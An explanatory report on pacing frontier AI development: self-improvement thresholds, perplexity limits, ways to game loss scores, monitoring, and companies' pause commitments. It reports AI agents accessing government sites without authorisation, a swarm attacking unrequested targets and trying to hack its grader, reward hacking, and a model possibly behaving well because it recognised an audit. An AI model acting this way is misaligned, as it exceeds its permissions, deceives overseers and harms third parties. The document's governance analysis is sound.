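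Because of the same ambiguity, two statements that seem to conflict can both be true. Suppose that Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old pace, and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could then truthfully say, as it did in August, that AI had not yet doubled its speed, and METR could truthfully report that the speed had doubled.

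This dispute affects how a government could slow the loop. If AI labour alone drives the acceleration, the government would have to restrict what models can do or how companies use them. If AI labour speeds up research only with extra chips, limiting the chips would slow the research as well, and chips are much easier to count than ideas. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules on research computing.

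### Crossed, or about to be

In early November, days before METR published its report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, which a company files with the US financial regulator before first selling shares to the public. Cotra quotes this wording but thinks, based on METR's report and the text of the policy, that Anthropic seems to have met the threshold already.

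The two positions are closer than they appear. An estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, and "may imminently meet" describes it fairly. METR's overall judgment was "about 2", which on an ordinary reading meets a threshold of 2, and METR thought it plausible that the company had reached it by July. Anthropic also saw the redacted evidence, which neither Cotra nor the public has seen. METR saw that evidence too, however, and still could not exclude a figure as low as 1.3.

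The wording of the rule favors Cotra's argument, because neither condition requires certainty. The first covers progress that Anthropic "expects" as well as progress it observes, so a company that thinks it may be about to reach the threshold is close to admitting that it has. The second requires only that AI is a *plausible* cause, and METR thinks it is the main one. The strongest argument on Anthropic's side is that the rule compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace, and METR's headline figure doesn't use that baseline.

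Only Anthropic can declare that it has crossed its own threshold, and METR's finding that it plausibly had done so in July changed nothing by itself. METR also published its view of the July models only on 5 November, almost four months later. If progress really had doubled, Anthropic had by then made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace. Cotra warns that if each speed-up leads to the next, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on one year of uncertain data and assumes that no new bottlenecks appear. Even so, a threshold meant as an early warning has to be measurable in less than a year.

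### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own research and reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index was rising steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

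Both companies could be right about their own progress, because they use different internal indexes and Google DeepMind may have started from a faster pace. Suppose that two laboratories each gain 20 index points a year, and that one used to gain 10 and the other 16. The first has an acceleration factor of 2 and reaches Anthropic's threshold, while the second has a factor of 1.25 and doesn't, although its models are improving just as fast. Comparing each company with its own past helps detect change, but it would be an odd basis for deciding which laboratory should stop.

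Google DeepMind's account has also shifted. In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Without an outside assessment like METR's, nobody can tell whether the research sped up within weeks or the two statements use the term differently.

### The three measures Anthropic published

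In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that companies regularly publish figures from which outsiders could follow the pace of development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures and gives a snapshot of each from inside the company:

- how much of AI R&D is done by AI itself
- how well people can oversee, and intervene in, what AI agents do on the company's systems
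- how the company divides its computing power

The first is why the public is interested in the share of research that Claude leads, which was 26% in September. That share could serve as a leading indicator, because a company can count who did the work this month without waiting a year for a trend in benchmark scores. But it doesn't measure speed. If Claude took over 90% of the research and did it no faster than people had, the share would more than triple while the acceleration factor stayed at 1. Research could also speed up greatly with the share at zero, if people nominally led every project and AI let them finish each one in a tenth of the time.

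The second measure doesn't track pace either, but it is relevant to whether a fast pace is dangerous. Of all the measures in these schemes, it comes closest to a check on the manager who approves 400 proposals a day without reading them. A rule that applies only when progress doubles would not cover a company with an acceleration factor of 1.5, even if nobody was watching its agents.

The third could help with the dispute over credit. If Anthropic published how many chips went to research experiments each quarter, Tadepalli's estimate could use the company's actual allocation instead of the one it should have chosen. A single figure wouldn't be enough, because the question is whether research computing grew faster after October 2025 than before.

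Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's visit showed the current limits of such access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

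## The proposal to limit models by how well they predict text

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could not establish whether the company had crossed its own threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits on perplexity, which is much easier to measure and reflects how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that all developers should use this measure and published OpenAI's own scores as a first step, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

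The essay calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a specific milestone. Then the next limit would apply. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), one possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Companies would also agree on shared testing methods and verify each other's safety claims. But Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

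Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a score of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki sees this as urgent because he thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring and alignment would keep up.

### How to calculate perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "I really like", for example, it might give "chocolate" a probability of 1/8. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses this sentence to explain the calculation. Testers look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is the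 *loss*, and perplexity is its exponential:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08, and the perplexity is 8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. It would get the same score by giving half of the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32, because the logarithms of 2 and 32 average to the logarithm of 8. Anyone can calculate the loss from the perplexity and vice versa, so a limit on one also limits the other.

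OpenAI reports its models' loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, or 47%, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732, or 48%, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Pachocki expects more abilities that would change the field to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, which is about where the typical probability reaches 50%. Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be, and suspects that nobody is testing for them. This makes it hard to choose a limit, because the scores rank models but nobody can tell from a score what a model will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI,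 that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which score.

### Why a prediction score makes an attractive limit

A model's ability at a particular task can jump. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Scores on a benchmark made of such tasks rise little for years, then leap, then level off once models have solved nearly all of them. Loss falls more smoothly and doesn't level off in this way, so developers have been able to keep using it for years.

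Loss is also easy to measure. Testers only need to run the model over a fixed set of text, while testing time horizons requires long tasks and timing skilled people as they do them. Unlike a count of training computation, loss reflects better methods as well as the use of more chips.

Perhaps the biggest advantage for a regulator is that developers can forecast the loss. It follows a fairly regular curve as they add computation, so they can train a few small models and extend the curve to a large one. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by 5%, and that a small model has a loss of 1.00. Models trained with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much computation should have losses of about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. If the limit were 0.88, the developer would know before paying for the largest training run that the model would cross it. OpenAI's lagging indicator, by contrast, requires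 months of evidence after research has sped up.

The published scores also show how little time there may be to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months, or by about February 2027, compared with a year and a half at the old rate. But the new trend rests on less than a year of data. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

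### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI should become smarter, subject to two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in full in a work of the same title. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold.

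In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI's pause in training in September hurt its competitive position. They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

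Three of the five elements of a rule are missing from their text. It does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers were keeping to it, or what would happen to one that broke it, which leaves enforcement entirely open. The other two elements are only partly there:

- **What the rule measures.** Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ". But they want a limit relative to people, and the perplexity scale has no mark for human ability. Nobody judges a scientist by how well they guess the next token in a file of code.
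- **What reaching the line triggers.** A developer would have to stop until it could show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but there is no test for this yet and nobody to judge the result.

The limits could also loosen by themselves, because Altman and Brockman would relax them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If human ability includes what people can do with AI's help, every new model would raise the limit for the next one. A duty to demonstrate safeguards could still stop a company if an outsider judged the demonstration, so Downes is too harsh in thinking that the whole proposal amounts to saying there are no limits. Downes would have a point if OpenAI were the judge.

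### Equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's essay, published Anthropic's own losses in return, and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

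The most serious problem is that developers calculate the loss before *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for good results. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use what it has already learned, for instance by working through a problem at length, and the loss does not reflect this improvement.

机器之心 gives Kaplan's figures. The losses come from each company's own test, so they can be compared only between models from the same company. The scores on the right are from the AECI, the internal capabilities index that METR used to estimate Anthropic's acceleration.

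| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but the last scored more than ten points above the first. For comparison, Anthropic gained less than five points between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in 2026. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and allowed its o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

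Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned in January 2025 that laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the way to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. METR's analysis also found that OpenAI's progress on the public capabilities index did not speed up as much as its progress on loss, so the relationship between the two has changed as well.

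The gap may matter more for a limit on self-improvement than for limits on other dangers. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that later training alone could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build smarter AI systems despite the limit. The three work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress.

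Pachocki had already acknowledged this gap, and the phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for measures that would cover it. Kaplan's figures are therefore a strong argument against using loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. Larsen and colleagues also think an incomplete limit is better than none, unless it crowds out better proposals, and that developers could add to it later.

### Making a model look worse than it is

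Under a limit on loss, a company close to the limit would want its model to score badly, which reverses the normal incentive. It is usually easier to make a model look worse than to make it look better.

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. This is because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, and a single infinite term makes the formula's average infinite.

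An auditor would notice an infinite score, but a developer could use the same trick to raise the score by a smaller amount. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to 1% of the tokens in the test. Each of those tokens now has a loss of 13.8 instead of about 0.76, which raises the average to 0.89. By this measure, one of OpenAI's 2026 models would appear roughly as good as GPT-4o from 2024. The developer could then undo the change with a little more training after the test.

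Kaplan's own examples are less obviously dishonest, according to 机器之心. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model at each training step, which lowers the loss. A company could raise the loss without making the finished model any worse by changing how it does this, training the model partly for a goal other than predicting the next token, or testing it on text in an unfamiliar format. A company might also do some of these things for good technical reasons, so an inspector could not assume that it was cheating.

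None of this would cost the company much, because customers pay for what a model can do and never see its loss. Kaplan thinks a capabilities index would be harder to game for the same reason. To get a low score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch a lie.

This argument works well for a model on sale but is weaker for one that a company keeps for its own research, since customers can't compare the reported score with their own experience. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the AECI, almost seven points above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. Models like this are also the most likely to speed up AI research.

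Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would notice the worst cheating and that developers could then improve the standard. The auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. The measurement would then take more work and require experts with access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

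### Moving the effort to a later stage

Kaplan also thinks a limit on pretraining would change how companies train their models. A company that was not allowed to lower its model's loss any further might take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and give it far more reinforcement learning. It could also move some ordinary next-token training into the later stage, where the limit would not apply.

This could make models more dangerous as well as harder to measure. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. If one rewards the wrong thing, a model can learn to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developers want, and more intense training makes the problem worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan links some recent incidents to flawed environments.

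Kaplan supports the argument with audits of four Claude models that went through this later training in the same period. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. On a scale where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

The comparison covers only four models, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. The models also differ in their pretraining, while Kaplan's claim is about adding much more reinforcement learning to a weak model. To test that claim, a company would have to train the same pretrained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each version.

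A serious argument for the limit is that better pretraining could weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, the main tool people now use to oversee models. This monitoring depends on models writing down their reasoning, and OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing it down. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well, and concludes that limiting only pretraining would be the greater risk. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

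Larsen and colleagues raise a different problem with timing. A limit on loss would stop companies from training better models, but not from finding better ways to train them. If the limit held for six months while that research continued, the first model trained afterwards might make most of six months' progress in one step. People would have spent those months learning to monitor the old model, and might find that their methods did not work on the new one. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could make the same jump earlier.

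Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile, because a later burst of progress does harm only if it outweighs the time gained. Developers could also lift the limit gradually. But Larsen and colleagues would much prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods too, which would be considerably harder to check than a score.

### Why 0.76 at one company is not 0.76 at another

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237. These figures don't show which company is ahead, because each tested its models on its own code, and some code is much easier to predict. A rule for both companies against models with a loss below 0.70 would not yet have stopped any OpenAI model with a published score, but it would have ruled out Claude 1, which scored 0.313 on Anthropic's test in 2023, and every model Anthropic has built since.

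Two models can get different scores even when they predict the same text equally well, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total loss of 800. Another model predicts the whole file equally well but uses longer tokens, so it splits the file into only 800. Its total loss is also 800, so its average is 1.00. OpenAI split text differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem.

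According to a summary of Kaplan's reply on a Japanese site, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. But even that comparison depends on whether the drops in loss are measured in absolute terms or as percentages. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 0.143 (16%), from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's fell by 0.042 (15%), from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's drop is more than three times as large in absolute terms but almost the same as a percentage.

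The percentages may also mislead. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss must have a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 on OpenAI's test would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki lists the unknown minimum among the weaknesses of the measure, since small improvements close to it could correspond to large gains in ability.

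Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared set of test text. That would remove the largest obstacle to a common limit. The text would have to stay secret, because a company that knew it was mainly Python code could leave Python out of pretraining, get a poor score, and teach the model Python later. On an ordinary benchmark, companies might instead cheat by training on the questions to raise their scores.

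### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of measurement. According to 机器之心, these are the fully trained model's score on an index such as the ECI, internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how involved people remain. The last resembles the figures that Anthropic began publishing in September.

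Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators, who could test models before release, and OpenAI has committed to having such evaluators too. Kaplan also mentions an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research, to allow time for testing.

The additions would fix several of the faults above. An index score would have separated o3 from GPT-4.5, and evaluators could examine the internal models that customers never see. A company would gain less by moving its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the later measures would capture the result. But some of the new measures have problems too. METR found that different analyses of the same index gave very different accelerations for Anthropic.

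Anybody who sees the score and the limit can tell whether a company has crossed a limit based on one number, but if there are four, somebody has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each measure has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 10% chance of a false alarm on a safe one, and that their errors are independent. If any one measure can stop the company, the rule catches 99% of dangerous models but also stops 34% of safe ones. If the company is stopped only when all four flag the model, the rule almost never stops a safe model, but it catches only 24% of dangerous ones. Letting experts weigh the evidence might do better than either rule, but the company could then try to persuade them.

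Negotiations would also be harder, because rival companies would have to agree on four limits and how to combine them. Each company would have a reason to favour the measures on which it was furthest from reaching the limit. Pachocki's proposal would face the same difficulty once someone specified its "other measurements".

A drafter could keep some of the simplicity by using the measures for different decisions. Loss would determine whether a planned training run could go ahead, because developers can forecast it. A bad result on the other measures could then bar a company from using the finished model in its research, but a good result would never excuse a loss beyond the limit. Such a rule would block some safe models, and companies would object. It would also need someone with the authority to refuse. Larsen and colleagues support even the simple version of the perplexity limit only if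 "a reasonable third party" adjudicates it, and Pachocki did not name one.

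## Anthropic's withdrawn pledge and OpenAI's training pause

A company can limit itself without waiting for its rivals to agree or for an outsider to get the authority to refuse it permission. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training if its safeguards fell short, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, and later complained that the pause had made it lose ground to competitors that might be less careful.

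### The promise to stop

Anthropic made its promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards the company would need at each level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development. For example, if a new model could have helped someone build a biological weapon, and the company's security was too weak to stop thieves from copying the model, Anthropic would have had to stop until its security was good enough, even if that took a year and a competitor released a similar model in the meantime.

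Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company was no longer tying itself to the mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes work because he can't undo them himself, whereas Anthropic could always withdraw its rule.

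Jared Kaplan told TIME magazine that Anthropic withdrew the pledge because stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism, and because unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a fuller version of the argument from the new policy. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

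The strength of this argument depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops for a year, the rival overtakes it after three months, and for the other nine months a company that may be less careful has the best model in the world. If it stops for two months, it is still a month ahead, and the best model arrives two months later than it would have. The argument therefore supports limiting the length of the promised pause at least as well as it supports dropping the promise.

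Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Kaplan's explanation was that AI was now advancing rapidly, so a pause would set the company back further. But a pause would also be most useful when AI is advancing rapidly, and a company that gives up its limit because its rivals are moving fast will give it up in any serious race. Karpf (2026) concludes more broadly, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the public should not entrust this decision to the companies or their chief executives.

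Anthropic replaced the promise with published risk reports, and its threshold of doubled progress serves only as a warning. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic concluded it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

Anthropic still makes a weaker promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under the old policy, doubts about the safeguards were a reason to stop, but now the company continues unless it becomes convinced that the whole project is unsafe. A company that has raised money to carry out that project will not be easily convinced.

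### OpenAI stops training, twice

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training while Anthropic was explaining why it did not need to pause. OpenAI did so because of the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

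OpenAI used the pause to attack its own research systems to find weaknesses, cut riskier work off from the internet, and monitor much more of its training. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which alert staff if they find a likely breach of an important security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Most of the larger proposals don't require work to stop when nobody can settle such a question in time.

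OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Chips that could do 120 hours of work without monitoring can do only 100 with it. A competitor that skipped the monitoring would keep that advantage long after the pause ended. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" from the stronger security, but did not quantify them.

The second pause came in the week before 28 September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi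 Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI set a condition for resuming training that outsiders couldn't check, and it ended the pause based on its own confidence. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, no more than ten weeks after the pause began. The company had not announced that a model had crossed its Critical threshold for self-improvement. It paused because its agents had misbehaved, which is a good reason to pause but doesn't show that it would do so over the pace of research alone.

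In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complained that the pause had hurt the company's competitive position, and that it had no way of knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards. If OpenAI could see that its rivals were taking the same precautions, it would know that they were being held back too. Because it can't, it has to guess, and a company that overestimates its rivals' precautions falls behind.

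Anthropic made its own delays in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. The periods that the two companies held back work were short:

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
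| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Until confident in additional safeguards |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in AI research | 14 days |

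### What a lead is worth

Anthropic first called for the option of a slowdown on 4 June 2026, days after it filed confidentially to go public. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a recent funding round had valued the company at close to $1 trillion. According to Karpf, by September it was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was beating OpenAI commercially. Investors who pay such prices are paying for future models, which a slowdown would delay.

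Delay is also expensive. Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. A company that stops training still has to pay for its chips, although it can use some of them to serve customers or test safeguards.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November at $83 a share, in a record-breaking debut, and the shares later fell below that price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links this kind of pressure to the length of the waiting period, since Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days and Anthropic adopted 14. But the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced it, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think of caution, and they may have concluded that 14 days would cost the company very little.

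A limit on self-improvement would also restrict work that both companies want to do. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki softened this goal in a June 2026 post, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. They expected AI to do "a significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers, and warned that automating everything would be dangerous. But the post still listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals.

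Little of the work on self-improving AI is public. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, describes an October report as a rare look at how companies are trying to build the technology even as they warn about it. The secrecy gives companies another reason to hurry, because they can't tell how close their competitors are.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. In response, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down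 or hold back.

Employees were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but would not limit self-improvement, because a model doesn't have to be on sale to write training code or run experiments. A company that uses less of its computing power to serve customers may also have more for research. For the same reason, OpenAI's training pause affected the self-improvement loop more than its delay of GPT-6.1 Astra did. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which affects the loop more directly than delaying a release.

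### Asking rivals to slow down too

In its June essay, Anthropic warned that systems able to build their own successors could arrive before most institutions were ready. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The leading developers would all have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed. In a June post published days later, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

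Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's call was not genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Giansiracusa also thought a slowdown was impossible, with or without China, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how its brake would work.

Amodei gave a fuller answer in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By then he thought AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer by helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face break-in also worried him. A swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

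Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when a group of campaigners called for one. The models of that time could not deceive people or act by themselves very much, so researchers would have learned little about how to control more advanced systems. The models of 2026 can do both, and researchers can study how they go wrong. Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time well. This is a reasonable explanation of what a slowdown would be for, but it is awkward for Anthropic given its history. By his account, the company's promise to pause was in place when a pause would have taught it little, and the company dropped the promise about seven months before he decided that the field needed more time.

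His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to verify it.

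Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, measurement. It left the second, the actual limit, for everyone to adopt together. That would need government support, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Outside evaluators would at least help with OpenAI's complaint, since they could tell a company whether its competitors were keeping to similar standards.

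Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Musk's reply doesn't refute Giansiracusa's prediction, because praising an essay does not commit him to anything.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning at the time. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay in front. Amodei says one advantage of a coordinated slowdown is that companies wouldn't have to give up their commercial position. He has a conflict of interest, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The leading company would probably sign only an agreement that left it in the lead.

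### Fourteen days

In November, Anthropic adopted a waiting period that is closer to a limit on self-improvement itself than anything else in these episodes. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and would like a law that requires a longer period.

A rule expressed in days avoids most of the measurement problems in the other cases. Nobody has to estimate an acceleration factor or choose between benchmarks, and an evaluator inside the company could check the logs to see when researchers began using the model. The end of training is open to some dispute, because a company could use a half-trained version in its research for months and start the 14 days only when the final version was ready. The company would also have to decide which models "advance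 the frontier".

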